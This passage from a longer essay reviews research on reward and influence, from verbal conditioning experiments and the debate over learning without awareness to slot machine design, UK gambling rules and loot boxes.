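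Among the 17 people who went through the periods in this order, opinions made up a median of 32% of statements at first, 56% while the student was rewarding them, and 33% afterwards. The other seven received agreement, then silence, then agreement, and their median went from 57% to 30% and back to 60%. All 24 people gave a larger share of opinions when the student rewarded them. None showed any sign of realising they were in an experiment, although some became angry when the agreement stopped. Verplanck himself didn't notice when an acquaintance he had told about the study tried the procedure on him.

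If these results were sound, they would be a very clear case of influence through motivation. The students rewarded people for stating any opinion, so nobody had to change their mind. But the students knew what they were supposed to find, decided what counted as an opinion, and in all but one case kept the tally by hand, disguised as doodles. Verplanck considered the possibility that they had invented their data and rejected it "without hesitation".

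In 1961 Nathan Azrin and his colleagues reported an attempt to repeat the experiment faithfully. Only two of their 19 student experimenters managed to follow the procedure, and there were signs that some students had made up some or all of their data. Four experienced experimenters then tried, but none could finish. When they stopped reacting, all 12 people they were talking to left the room within ten minutes. Roger Ulrich tried again with 151 students and published the results in 1962. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their data showed no significant effect of giving or withdrawing approval.

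Given these failures, Verplanck's figures are weak evidence. The walkouts are more believable because they also occurred in his experiment, where seven of the 24 participants left or fell silent before the final ten minutes were up. People seem to need some response to keep talking, though taking offense at a friend's silence is a simpler explanation than extinction.

Two other experiments rewarded people for taking a particular side. Hildum and Brown (1956) asked people about a philosophy of education and responded to answers on one side with either "good" or "mm-hmm". Saying "good" made the answers significantly more favourable, but "mm-hmm" had no effect. Since the researchers measured the answers during the interview, people may simply have been telling the interviewer what he seemed to want to hear.

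Kenrick, Neuberg and Cialdini's *Social Psychology* (2005) describes a 1965 study by Chester Insko in which interviewers telephoned students at the University of Hawaii about a proposed Springtime Aloha Week. With half of the students, the interviewers said "good" whenever an answer favoured the idea. With the other half, they said it whenever an answer opposed the idea. A week later, all the students filled in a questionnaire that asked about the festival among other questions on local issues. Those who had heard "good" for favourable answers were still more positive about the festival than those who had heard it for unfavourable ones.

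The delay and the disguise make politeness a less likely explanation. But the experiment had no group that went without praise, so the comparison can't show whether praise made one group warmer towards the festival, the other cooler, or both. Students' views of a festival are also easy to change, because few students can have had firm ones.

The result is also hard to use as evidence of influence through motivation, because "good" may have changed the students' attitudes by giving them information. If a pleasant interviewer approves of your favourable answers, you can infer that he likes the festival, and his opinion is some evidence about whether it is worth having.

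In *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, Ostrom and Goldstein (1970) tested the first step of this explanation with 90 psychology students. Each met a friendly interviewer whose questionnaire answers had been rigged to resemble her own. He then asked her about pay television and said "good" to answers on one side of the issue. Students thought he was more favourable to pay television when he had praised favourable answers, even if they had already read his view in a questionnaire. They took his praise as evidence of his opinion. A chatbot's approval could work in the same way, by leading users to believe that a well-informed system shares their view.

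Page (1969) suggested that experiments that condition attitudes get their results because participants notice what earns the reward, guess what the experiment is about and then cooperate. This explanation fits a laboratory interview better than a questionnaire given a week later, but Insko's students could have connected the questionnaire to the earlier interview.

### Whether adults learn from reward without knowing it

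Page's criticism was part of a larger dispute over whether reward affects what adults do when they haven't worked out what earns it. The claim that it does rested largely on an experiment Joel Greenspoon published in 1955. He asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "mm-hmm" after every plural noun. They said more plural nouns, apparently without knowing why.

Later researchers questioned participants in more detail. Levin, and later Spielberger and Levin, asked four brief questions at the end of a session and found people who seemed unaware of the rule but had learned anyway. When asked more detailed questions, many of these people turned out to have known something about the rule. Those who still seemed unaware had learned no more than a control group. A participant may also have a wrong theory that happens to produce the right behaviour. Someone who thinks the experimenter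 wants to find out about her will talk about herself more, and if such statements are rewarded, she will appear to have learned without awareness.

In *There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans* (1974), William Brewer argued that adults form expectations about what leads to what, and act on them. His evidence included experiments in which people had learned to react to a signal that came before an electric shock. When the experimenter told them that there would be no more shocks, the reaction largely disappeared. An automatic connection between signal and response should have taken many trials without shocks to wear off.

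Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond developed this into a general theory in 2009. On their account, learning that one event goes with another means forming a proposition that can be true or false and that people can reason from, such as "pressing this key wins a token". *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes* tested one consequence, that words should produce some of the same effects as experience. The researchers told participants how often a neutral stimulus would appear with an unpleasant one and how often it would appear alone. These instructions changed how strongly people expected the unpleasant stimulus but not how much they liked the neutral one, the same pattern that real pairings produce.

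Supporters of the older view replied in several ways. In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), Verplanck argued that whether conditioning has occurred depends on how behaviour changes when rewards start and stop, not on what people say about it. Greenspoon objected that a long series of leading questions can create the awareness it is supposed to detect. People who know the rule at the end of an experiment also may not have known it at the start, since they might have worked it out by noticing that their own behaviour had changed.

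The best evidence for automatic learning comes from reflexes. As *In the Blink of an Eye* explains, Robert Clark and Larry Squire concluded that people can learn to blink at a signal for a puff of air without knowing that the two are connected, as long as they overlap. They also concluded that awareness is necessary if there is a gap between the two. Lovibond and David Shanks disputed the first conclusion. In a 1985 eyeblink experiment, Pierre Perruchet followed a tone with a puff of air half the time, at random. After several puffs in a row, people thought another was less likely (the gambler's fallacy), but they blinked more.

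Fear experiments have tended to suggest that conscious awareness matters. In *Conscious expectancy rather than associative strength elicits brain activity* (2023), Grégoire, Robinson and colleagues found that brain responses depended on what people consciously expected rather than on the strength of the learned association. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (2026) found no sign of learning, in behaviour or in electrical recordings from the scalp, among people who didn't know which signal came before the unpleasant event. The researchers in the 2026 study did not test learning from pleasant events, and they allowed that slower bodily reactions, such as sweating, might give a different result.

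The experiments by Skora and colleagues with briefly flashed symbols are more relevant to learning from rewards, and *The value of consciousness* (2025) treats them as close to decisive. A broader review in *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* is more cautious, noting that most of the human evidence shows only that awareness often accompanies learning, not that it causes learning.

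Brewer's title now looks too strong for blinking but roughly right for most of what adults do deliberately. The main exception is the cocaine users described by Robinson and Berridge, who favoured a button they called placebo, though they may have had a hunch they did not report.

### Failures to create habits

An action that people begin for a reward might still escape their conscious control if they repeat it until it becomes a habit. Long training has this effect on rats in the devaluation test. Before 2018, only one published experiment had shown the same effect in people. In it, 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate their fill of one. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

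de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce habits through longer training, including two that repeated the snack experiment. All five failed. In one of the others, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and watched whether they went on pressing the pedal for that side. The extra practice did not make them more likely to do so.

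Ninety-nine trials is not much practice compared with everyday life, and a student who has just watched someone unplug an electrode has good reason to think about what she is doing. Habits may appear mainly when people are tired, hurried or thinking about something else. The failures show that researchers can't assume a habit has formed just because someone has repeated a rewarded action many times, but they don't show that people have no habits.

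Some later attempts to induce habits in people have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game to train people outside the laboratory, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players were more likely than others to stop once the reward had lost its value, despite having had more practice and more rewards. Heavy use of an app is therefore a poor sign of habit on its own. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and they have yet to show that the task predicts real-life habits.

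### Knowing what brings a reward and agreeing with it

If adults usually have to know what earns a reward before it changes what they do, influence through motivation involves at least one belief. The student with the Spanish app must have some idea that opening it tends to bring an amusing reply. That belief is true, and she could hold it while also thinking that she spends too much time on the app. Similarly, a patient can know exactly what a clean sample is worth without having changed his mind about cocaine. Brewer's argument counts against the idea that rewards work on people who don't know what they are responding to, but it is compatible with rewards working on people who never agreed that they should act differently.

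If Brewer is right, the belief that matters most is what people expect to get from the next message, so researchers should ask about that expectation. Convincing people that the chatbot has become dull should then reduce their visits immediately.

Praise needs a further comparison because it can both please people and inform them. Researchers could tell one group that a timer triggers the compliments, regardless of what they write, and let another group believe that the compliments reflect a judgement of their work. Both groups would read the same compliments, but only the second would have reason to treat them as evidence of how good their work was. If praise affected both groups equally, its effect would be unlikely to depend on what people inferred from it about their work. A smaller effect in the group that knew about the timer would be harder to interpret, because a compliment triggered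 by a timer is probably less enjoyable as well as less informative.

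## Slot machines

Slot machines already work rather like the timer in that experiment. A random number generator determines when the lights flash and the music plays, whatever the player does, and on modern machines this often happens when the player has lost money. The music can mislead people into thinking they have won, but they may also simply enjoy it. Gambling researchers have made some progress in separating the two effects.

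### How a modern machine works

Older slot machines had three reels and a single line on which the symbols had to match. A video slot machine usually has five reels, and players can bet on many lines at once, some straight and others zigzagging across the screen.

A slot machine's reels only display the result, which a random number generator determines. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes a generator that runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand per second. Pressing the button selects the value the generator has reached, and the machine then shows the matching symbols. Practice doesn't help, and a long run of losses doesn't make a win more likely. Players can't tell which spin will pay, as on a variable-ratio schedule.

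The payback rate is the share of all money bet that a machine returns to players in the long run. In Ontario it is between 85% and 98%, according to *The Player and The Machine* (Graydon, 2017). At 90%, someone who bets $1 per spin loses an average of 10 cents each time. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) puts the usual pace at one spin every three to six seconds. At that pace, the average loss is between $60 and $120 an hour.

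Suppose a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, or $1 in total. Three matching symbols land on one line and pay six times the 5-cent bet, or 30 cents. The other 19 lines pay nothing, so she has lost 70 cents. But the machine outlines the three symbols, counts up her 30 cents in a box labelled "win" and plays the same chimes as for a real win. If all 20 lines had lost, it would have gone quiet.

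Dixon and colleagues use the term "loss disguised as a win" for a spin that pays back less than the player bet but still sets off the machine's winning lights and sounds. They obtained the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania through a freedom of information request and worked through all 259 million possible outcomes. A player who bets on one line never has a disguised loss. With all 15 lines in play, 18.4% of spins are disguised losses and only 14.2% are real wins.

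On another commercial game that Graydon describes, real wins made up 15% of spins with one line and 18% with 20 lines. But with 20 lines, another 30% of spins were disguised losses, so players heard a celebration on 48% of spins. This makes discouraging runs much rarer. With one line, about one in five sets of ten spins would pass without any celebration, compared with about one in 700 with 20 lines.

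### Losses that feel like wins

Dixon and colleagues studied reactions to disguised losses in students who hadn't played a slot machine in the past year. The students put $200 of the researchers' money into a Lobstermania machine and bet $3.75 on every spin. Among the 40 with usable recordings, skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with sweating, increased about as much after disguised losses as after wins, and less after ordinary losses. Their heart rates, however, slowed more after real wins than after disguised losses.

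Lights and music might raise skin conductance without being rewarding, but other studies looked at behaviour. Gamblers tend to pause slightly after a reward before they spin again. In an experiment that Graydon summarises, researchers measured this pause after a payout of two credits. It was about as long on a 20-line game, where the payout left the player 18 credits down, as on a one-line game, where the payout was a profit.

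Many players also mistake disguised losses for wins. When researchers asked novices to classify each spin aloud, 82.5% called disguised losses wins, and most of the novices gave no sign of knowing they had lost money. In another experiment, people played 200 spins on either three or six lines. Both groups had a similar number of real wins, but the six-line group had more disguised losses and thought they had won more often.

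Sound seems to be an important reason players overestimate their wins. Graydon cites two experiments in which celebratory sounds contributed to the overestimates. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 studies of disguised losses and also attributed the overestimates to the sights and sounds of winning. The effect may weaken when disguised losses are too frequent. Players overestimated their wins more on a machine with disguised losses on 18% of spins than on one with 30%, perhaps because they notice when their balance keeps falling despite the celebratory sounds.

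Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential*, looked for signs of a similar confusion in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 32 people who rarely gambled. Each person placed 360 bets of 90 credits on a simplified slot game without sound. The researchers focused on the reward positivity, a signal that usually appears about a quarter of a second after good news.

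| Payout (credits) | Net result (credits) | Average signal (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90 | 3.8 |
| 30 | −60 | 7.3 |
| 50 | −40 | 8.0 |
| 130 | +40 | 8.3 |
| 150 | +60 | 8.3 |
| 450 | +360 | 9.7 |

The response to disguised losses was much closer to the response to small wins than to ordinary losses. On one theory, the reward positivity reflects a positive reward prediction error, meaning an outcome better than expected. But the average bet lost 9 credits, so a loss of 40 or 60 was worse than a player should have expected. If the theory is right, the players' brains were treating the payout as the reward and largely ignoring the bet.

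Another possible explanation is that people saw the task as limiting their losses, so they may reasonably have been pleased to lose 40 credits rather than 90. Myles and colleagues reply that breaking even doesn't usually produce this signal when people could have won. They also acknowledge that disguised losses looked different on the screen from ordinary ones, which might account for part of the result. An earlier study using a card game found that responses to similar outcomes looked more like responses to losses, though that game lacked a slot machine's visual disguise.

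The behavioural evidence is also hard to interpret, because disguised losses are smaller than ordinary ones. Participants in the brain study could choose between two identical games before each bet. They switched games after 33% of ordinary losses, 24% of disguised losses and 18% of small wins. In data from 8,636 accounts with Norway's state-owned gambling company, players were more likely to stop after an ordinary loss than after a disguised one. Both results could mean that disguised losses are rewarding, or just that people mind smaller losses less.

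### Correcting the false belief

If disguised losses work by making people believe they have won, telling them the truth should help. Graydon tested this with 58 students who had little or no recent experience of slot machines. Some watched an animation of less than four minutes that explained disguised losses, while the others watched one about the button that stops the reels. Everyone then played two games of 200 spins. Both games had 19 real wins, but one had four disguised losses and the other had 46.

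Students who had seen the irrelevant animation thought they had won more often in the game with many disguised losses. Those who had seen the explanation correctly described disguised losses as losses, and the overestimate disappeared. This part of the effect therefore works through belief, and a short explanation can remove it, at least briefly and in novices.

Regular gamblers may need more than one explanation. Other researchers showed people a nine-minute animation about a different mistake, the belief that a machine is due to pay out after a run of losses. The improvement was still present 30 days later in a sample from the general community, but it faded over time in a sample of gamblers at risk of developing a problem.

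A player can also know that she has lost and still enjoy the chimes. In another of Graydon's experiments, people played 100 spins and could then continue as long as they liked, without knowing that every further spin would lose. Graydon concluded from such experiments that disguised losses could lead people to keep gambling while losing money. People also tended to choose games with disguised losses over games without them, even though all the games had 20 lines. To find out how much these effects depend on mistaking these losses for wins, researchers could explain disguised losses first and then measure how long people play. Myles and colleagues suggest a similar follow-up to their own study, to test whether the brain response shrinks when people know about disguised losses.

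It's also unclear how much any feature of this kind matters outside the laboratory. Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, cite a study of more than 40,000 online casino players in which eight measurable features of the games explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made. They point out that a feature with little effect on most players could still do a lot of harm to a minority. In their own experiment, 990 online slot players were more likely to keep playing after a loss than after a win, which simple accounts of reinforcement don't easily explain.

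### The dispute about near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries followed by a lemon. In basketball, hitting the rim helps a player adjust the next shot, but a near miss on a slot machine has no bearing on the next spin. Yet the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing, and noted that this kind of reinforcement "costs the owner of the device nothing". Design documents show that some machines produce near misses far more often than chance would.

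Barton and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and concluded that near misses motivate people to keep playing. Near misses produced large responses in 10 of the 11 studies that measured skin conductance, and brain-imaging studies found activity in areas associated with reward. Yet players often rated near misses as less pleasant than other outcomes, even in some of the experiments where near misses affected their motivation to play. This resembles the separation between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge found in addiction.

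Pisklak and colleagues object that few of these studies counted bets. They also find problems with the best-known studies that did. In one, participants who continued to see near misses after the wins had stopped played longer than those who saw only ordinary losses. But in the training phase, unlike on real slot machines, every win had come immediately after a near miss. There were 12 near misses and nine wins, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, and it was sensible to keep playing when one appeared.

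Another frequently cited experiment gave people near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After the wins stopped, the three groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins. A few very persistent people could have produced the middle group's higher average. Another team later ran three experiments based partly on this one. Only one found that the frequency of near misses affected persistence, and the most effective frequency in it was 66%.

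Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, in which pigeons pecked a key to start a display of three lights and received food when all three turned red. After training, the researchers stopped the food and replaced the winning pattern with either a near miss, in which the first two lights were red, or a control pattern, in which the last two were red. If near misses are reinforcing, the pigeons should have pecked more with near misses than with the control pattern. In one experiment, eight pigeons averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with the control pattern. In a second version, where blue lights marked the losing positions, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant.

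The human version cost 5 cents per play and paid 40 cents for a win. Of 296 students, 178 were still playing when the wins stopped after 300 plays. Again, those who then saw extra near misses did not differ significantly from those who saw the control pattern.

These results don't firmly establish that near misses have no effect. The researchers calculated that the pigeon data barely favoured either conclusion, and that the human data were only about 2.4 times as likely if near misses had no effect as if they had one. In a further experiment, they trained pigeons to associate a light with food, and the birds pecked at the light in anticipation. Even this light didn't make them persist for longer once the food had stopped. The method may therefore be poor at detecting reinforcement by signals of reward, which is a problem for both the new null results and the earlier positive ones.

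Evidence from other kinds of gambling also suggests that people don't always act on an urge to gamble. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a preregistered 2020 experiment by Stange and Dixon in which near misses on scratch cards increased the urge to gamble but not how often people bought more cards. An analysis of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a real casino found no sign that near misses made them bet more or play longer. Near misses probably excite people, but the evidence that they prolong play is weak. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak calls for further tests with other groups, especially problem gamblers.

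### Playing in order to keep playing

In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes many regular machine gamblers for whom winning had become secondary, whereas all these experiments are based on the assumption that players want to win. Schüll spent years among gamblers and game designers in Las Vegas. The gamblers she describes played to stay in what they called the machine zone, a state of absorption in which they stopped noticing time, other people and their money worries. They valued winnings mainly as money for more play, and some found a big win annoying because it broke the rhythm.

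Small payouts suit someone who plays for absorption because they let her play for longer. If a machine paid nothing back, $20 would last for 20 spins at $1 each. At a payback rate of 90%, it lasts for an average of 200. Dixon and colleagues quote a designer, interviewed by Schüll, who described players "putting 25 in and winning 15 back" over and over while feeling that they were winning all the time. But someone who plays for absorption doesn't need to feel that she is winning. She may know exactly how much she is losing and regard it as the price of an hour without worries, so an animation about disguised losses would probably do little to change her behaviour.

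Her reward also arrives more reliably than the money. If she wants to be absorbed, almost any spin will do, as long as the next one follows quickly. This could explain why speed matters so much in gambling, although Schüll's interviews don't show how many players are like this. Many of the people Schüll interviewed had serious gambling problems, and they were describing their motives in retrospect.

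### Rules that changed the machines

In October 2021 the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, banned online slots from using sounds or images that suggest a win when the player gets back no more than the stake. It also required each spin to last at least 2.5 seconds, banned automatic play and features that speed up the game, and made companies display how long people had played and how much they had won or lost.

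The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared the six months before the new rules with the six months after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slots sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Slots stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Online gambling accounts losing over £50 a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Online gambling accounts losing over £200 a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
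| Online gambling accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

All the changes are in the right direction, but most are small. Sessions of over an hour made up a smaller share of slots sessions, but their number rose by about 6% because the average number of sessions grew from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month. Players were no better at keeping to their planned time, and they still described slots as easy to become engrossed in. The Gambling Commission found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less, which suggests the celebrations had added little to their enjoyment.

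We can't tell how much of this was due to the ban on celebrating losses, because all the rules took effect together and there was no comparison group. The study also compared spring and summer with autumn and winter, when people may gamble differently. Many players already played more slowly than the new limit, so it made no difference to them.

Britain has nevertheless extended the approach to other online casino games. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Remote game design changes*, the new rules, which took effect on 17 January 2025, include a similar ban on celebrating losses and a minimum of five seconds per game.

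The government then limited bets on online slots to £5 per spin from April 2025, and to £2 for adults under 25 from May 2025. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the limits took effect. Companies took £3.82 per session from slots players, down from £4.01, and the average session fell from 136 spins to 124. But some companies had changed how they measured sessions, which makes these figures hard to compare.

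Total revenue and total spins, which don't depend on how companies define a session, both rose. Companies took £773 million from slots, 12% more than a year earlier, while the number of spins grew by 7%, so they took about 5% more per spin despite the cap. The limits may still have protected the people who had been placing the largest bets, since the average loss can rise while the largest losses fall. NatCen, a research organisation, is evaluating the limits independently, and the Gambling Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

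In September 2026, the regulator confirmed standards that will require many new machines in casinos, arcades and betting shops to ask players to set limits on time and losses before they start. Evans (2026) reports in *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* that players can choose limits of up to 60 minutes and £450 or accept defaults of 20 minutes and £150, but they can't play without limits. The rules take effect in stages between March 2027 and October 2028. A forced stop might help someone absorbed in the game more than correcting her beliefs about winning would.

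Existing machines are exempt from the limits, according to *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026). Some venues may therefore have old and new machines side by side, which would give researchers the comparison group that the 2021 changes lacked. But players who dislike the limits could switch to an older machine, and those who play the most have the strongest reason to do so.

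## Loot boxes

A loot box is a container in a video game that players pay to open without knowing what is inside. Chance decides the result, as on a slot machine, but the prize is usually a costume, a character or a weapon for use in the game. Every box contains something, so developers can argue that nobody risks losing. Petrova (2026) explains in *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* that this often keeps loot boxes outside gambling law. Players spent more than $15 billion on them in 2020, according to Amano and Simonov (2024).

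### What a rare prize costs

Games usually sort prizes into tiers, from common to very rare. Players often pay in an in-game currency bought with real money, so they have to convert the price back to see what a box costs. Some games let players sell what they win. Garea, Drummond and colleagues cite research in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box* showing that more than 90% of people who sell these items get back less than the box cost.

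Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the prize a player wants. On average, she will need to buy 1/0.01 = 100 boxes, which cost $200. But the chance of not getting the prize in n boxes is 0.99^n, so about 37% of players who buy 100 boxes will get only common items.

| Share of players who have the prize | Boxes opened | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | $22 |
| 50% | 69 | $138 |
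| 90% | 230 | $460 |
| 99% | 459 | $918 |

Many games limit bad luck with what players call a pity timer. The chance of a rare prize rises as a player opens more boxes, often until it reaches 100%, and then resets. If the game above guaranteed the prize after 99 failures, nobody would pay more than $200, and the average cost would fall to about $127.

A guarantee also gives players a reason to keep buying. Someone who has opened 90 boxes without success in this game is at most ten boxes, or $20, from the prize, whereas a slot machine player on a losing run is no closer to winning. If she stops, she gives up most of what she has paid for. Players seem to like the arrangement anyway. In *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022), a survey of Chinese gamers, 87% of loot box buyers thought pity timers were appropriate.

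### Hidden odds and visible winners

Players can't work out these costs unless they know the odds, and companies often publish only some of them. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apex Legends gives odds only for whole tiers. If a tier with a 1% chance contains five equally likely items, a player's chance of getting the one she wants is 0.2% per box, and getting it costs $1,000 on average. Games also publicise good luck. In Clash Royale, players get a message when a member of their clan first wins a high-value item, but not when someone wins an ordinary one.

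Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues tested both practices with 802 people, who acted as buyers and sellers of simple lotteries. Each lottery had a 1% chance of a jackpot of between 100 and 180, a larger chance of a prize of 10, and otherwise paid nothing. Some sellers could merge the odds of the two prizes into one figure, some could show buyers the five best results from 400 random draws, and others could do both. Those five results would typically include about four jackpots.

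More than 80% of sellers with such options used them, and buyers were willing to pay up to six times the lottery's average payout. The buyers knew exactly how the researchers had generated the five results, but the display still influenced them. Buyers who saw the misleading presentations overestimated their chance of winning the jackpot, and in the statistical analysis this overestimate accounted for all of the extra money they were willing to pay.

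This is influence through belief, but the researchers deliberately ran the lotteries without the animations and sounds that might make a box fun to open whatever it contains. Amano and Simonov used data from a real mobile game to estimate why people bought its loot boxes. Regular players valued the boxes mainly because the contents helped them play, while high spenders got most of the value from the boxes themselves. If those high spenders are paying for the thrill of opening a box, correcting their beliefs about the odds may do little to stop them.

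### The link with problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more symptoms of problem gambling, such as betting more than they can afford or trying to win back losses. Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies with a total of 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26. Another meta-analysis, *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), found a correlation of 0.27. A correlation of this size means that one measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

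The 15 studies were all in Western countries, and their results varied widely. In China, Xiao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07, which was not statistically significant. But they could calculate it only for the 87 participants who had gambled in the past year. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from about −0.14 to 0.28, so this result doesn't contradict the Western ones.

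Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that problem gambling was much more strongly linked to loot boxes than to other in-game purchases (5.4% of the variation compared with 0.4%). This suggests that the link may not be due only to people with gambling problems overspending on everything. Petrova describes a newer survey of 3,709 Canadians who gamble at least monthly and also play video games. Over half of those who bought loot boxes met the criteria for moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of the others. Loot boxes remained linked to gambling problems after the researchers accounted for other kinds of betting, and only electronic gambling machines had a stronger link.

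Random prizes alone may not produce this pattern. Packs of collectable cards also have unknown contents, yet earlier research cited by Garea and colleagues found no link between buying them and problem gambling. Luke Clark, who studies gambling at the University of British Columbia, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that he considers loot boxes riskier because a player who misses a prize can immediately buy another box to try again.

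None of these surveys can show which came first. Loot boxes might lead players to start gambling, or people who already gamble might seek them out. An appetite for risk could also lead people to both.

### Whether loot boxes lead to gambling

Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future*, surveyed gamers aged 18 to 26 (415 non-gamblers and 221 gamblers) and contacted them again six months later. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling, and they spent more on gambling. Spending on items with known contents predicted neither. There were also signs of a link in the other direction, as people who did not use loot boxes at first later spent more on loot boxes if they had more mistaken ideas about gambling.

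*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025), a second study by the group, had much less data. Only 54 non-gamblers completed both surveys, and seven of them reported gambling at the second. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting to gamble, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The analysis favoured a link only when the researchers used the first study's estimates as a starting point, so it does not independently confirm the link. Loot box spending did predict how much people later spent on gambling, even in the new data alone.

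The researchers counted people as non-gamblers if they said they did not currently gamble. Of the 83 people in this group at the start, 35 had gambled before, so some of the seven may have been returning to gambling.

Younger players are a greater concern because they can't legally gamble in most places. In *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*, González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,213 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 17 twice, six months apart. A quarter had bought loot boxes by the first survey, and these pupils were 2.28 times as likely as the others to report online gambling at the second. But they had already been 2.87 times as likely to do so at the first. The researchers did not exclude pupils who already gambled, so the later difference may be largely due to them.

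A Belgian study by Eva Grosemans and colleagues, *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* (2025), gives clearer evidence on whether gambling-like features in games lead to gambling or the reverse. More than 2,000 people aged 10 to 17 answered each of two surveys a year apart, but only 561 answered both. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each behaviour predicted later changes in the other. Contact with gambling-like features predicted more gambling a year later, but gambling did not predict more contact with those features.

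The effect was modest. The features included prize wheels, simulated casino games and gambling videos as well as loot boxes, and the researchers counted anyone who had done any of these things even once in the past year. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), Hibai López González of the University of Barcelona interpreted the result as showing that such games come first and lead to real-money gambling. But this kind of model can't rule out a third factor, such as a growing appetite for risk, that draws teenagers first to these games and later to gambling.

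Attitudes to gambling and the intention to gamble played a significant part in the Belgian result, so a conditioned taste for unpredictable rewards may explain only part of it. Some teenagers may have started gambling because the games had made it look normal or appealing, which would be partly a change of belief.

### A game that stopped selling them

Removing loot boxes from a game tests their influence more directly than following players over time does. In March 2019, the online game Heroes of the Storm stopped selling them, although players could still earn them by playing and buy specific items. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* (Zendle, 2019) surveyed 112 players just before the change and again about two months later.

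The 15 problem gamblers reported spending an average of $83.86 on the game in the month before the first survey and $48.46 in the month before the second, a drop of 42%. The 59 players with no sign of gambling problems averaged $8.47 both times. The drop is evidence against the idea that problem gamblers simply overspend on whatever a game sells, because in that case they should have spent the money on other items.

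The result is fragile because it rests on only 15 problem gamblers. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the drop was statistically significant in a test less sensitive to extreme values, but not in the standard test. People who report unusually high spending one month tend to report less later, and Zendle had no comparison group playing a game that kept its loot boxes.

Another problem is that Zendle removed 91 people from the first survey because they claimed to have spent more in a single session than in the whole month. Of these, 58 were problem gamblers, compared with only 15 in the main analysis. When the analysis included people with such impossible answers, problem gamblers' spending still fell, but so did low-risk gamblers' spending.

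Even a larger study of this kind would not show why spending fell. Removing loot boxes takes away both the pleasure of opening them and any false hopes about what they contain, whereas publishing the odds removes only the false hopes.

### Publishing the odds

China requires companies to publish the odds of loot box prizes. In the survey by Xiao and colleagues, 362 of the 428 buyers had seen such odds. Of those 362, 72.4% said the odds had not affected what they bought, 19.3% said they had bought fewer boxes, and 8.3% said they had bought more.

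These answers could have several explanations. Some players may have already guessed the odds correctly, while others may have known they were overpaying and wanted to open the boxes anyway. Some may have seen a percentage without working out what it meant for them. A player who reads "1%" may not realise that one person in ten will spend more than $460. Xiao and colleagues suggest that players may need other information, such as the total cost of a competitive account.

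Companies can also publish odds where few players will notice them. Earlier research cited in the survey found that only 5.5% of the top-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes in China displayed the odds automatically on the purchase page. The survey itself relied on players' own accounts of what had influenced them. A better test would randomly show some players the odds, others the likely total cost, and others neither, and record what they bought. If players who correctly predicted the cost kept buying at the same rate, false beliefs about the odds could not explain their spending.

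### Bans and self-regulation

Apple requires all games with loot boxes in its App Store to publish the odds. But when researchers checked the 100 top-grossing iPhone games in Britain, only 64% of those with loot boxes complied. The figure was 95.6% in mainland China, where the law requires disclosure.

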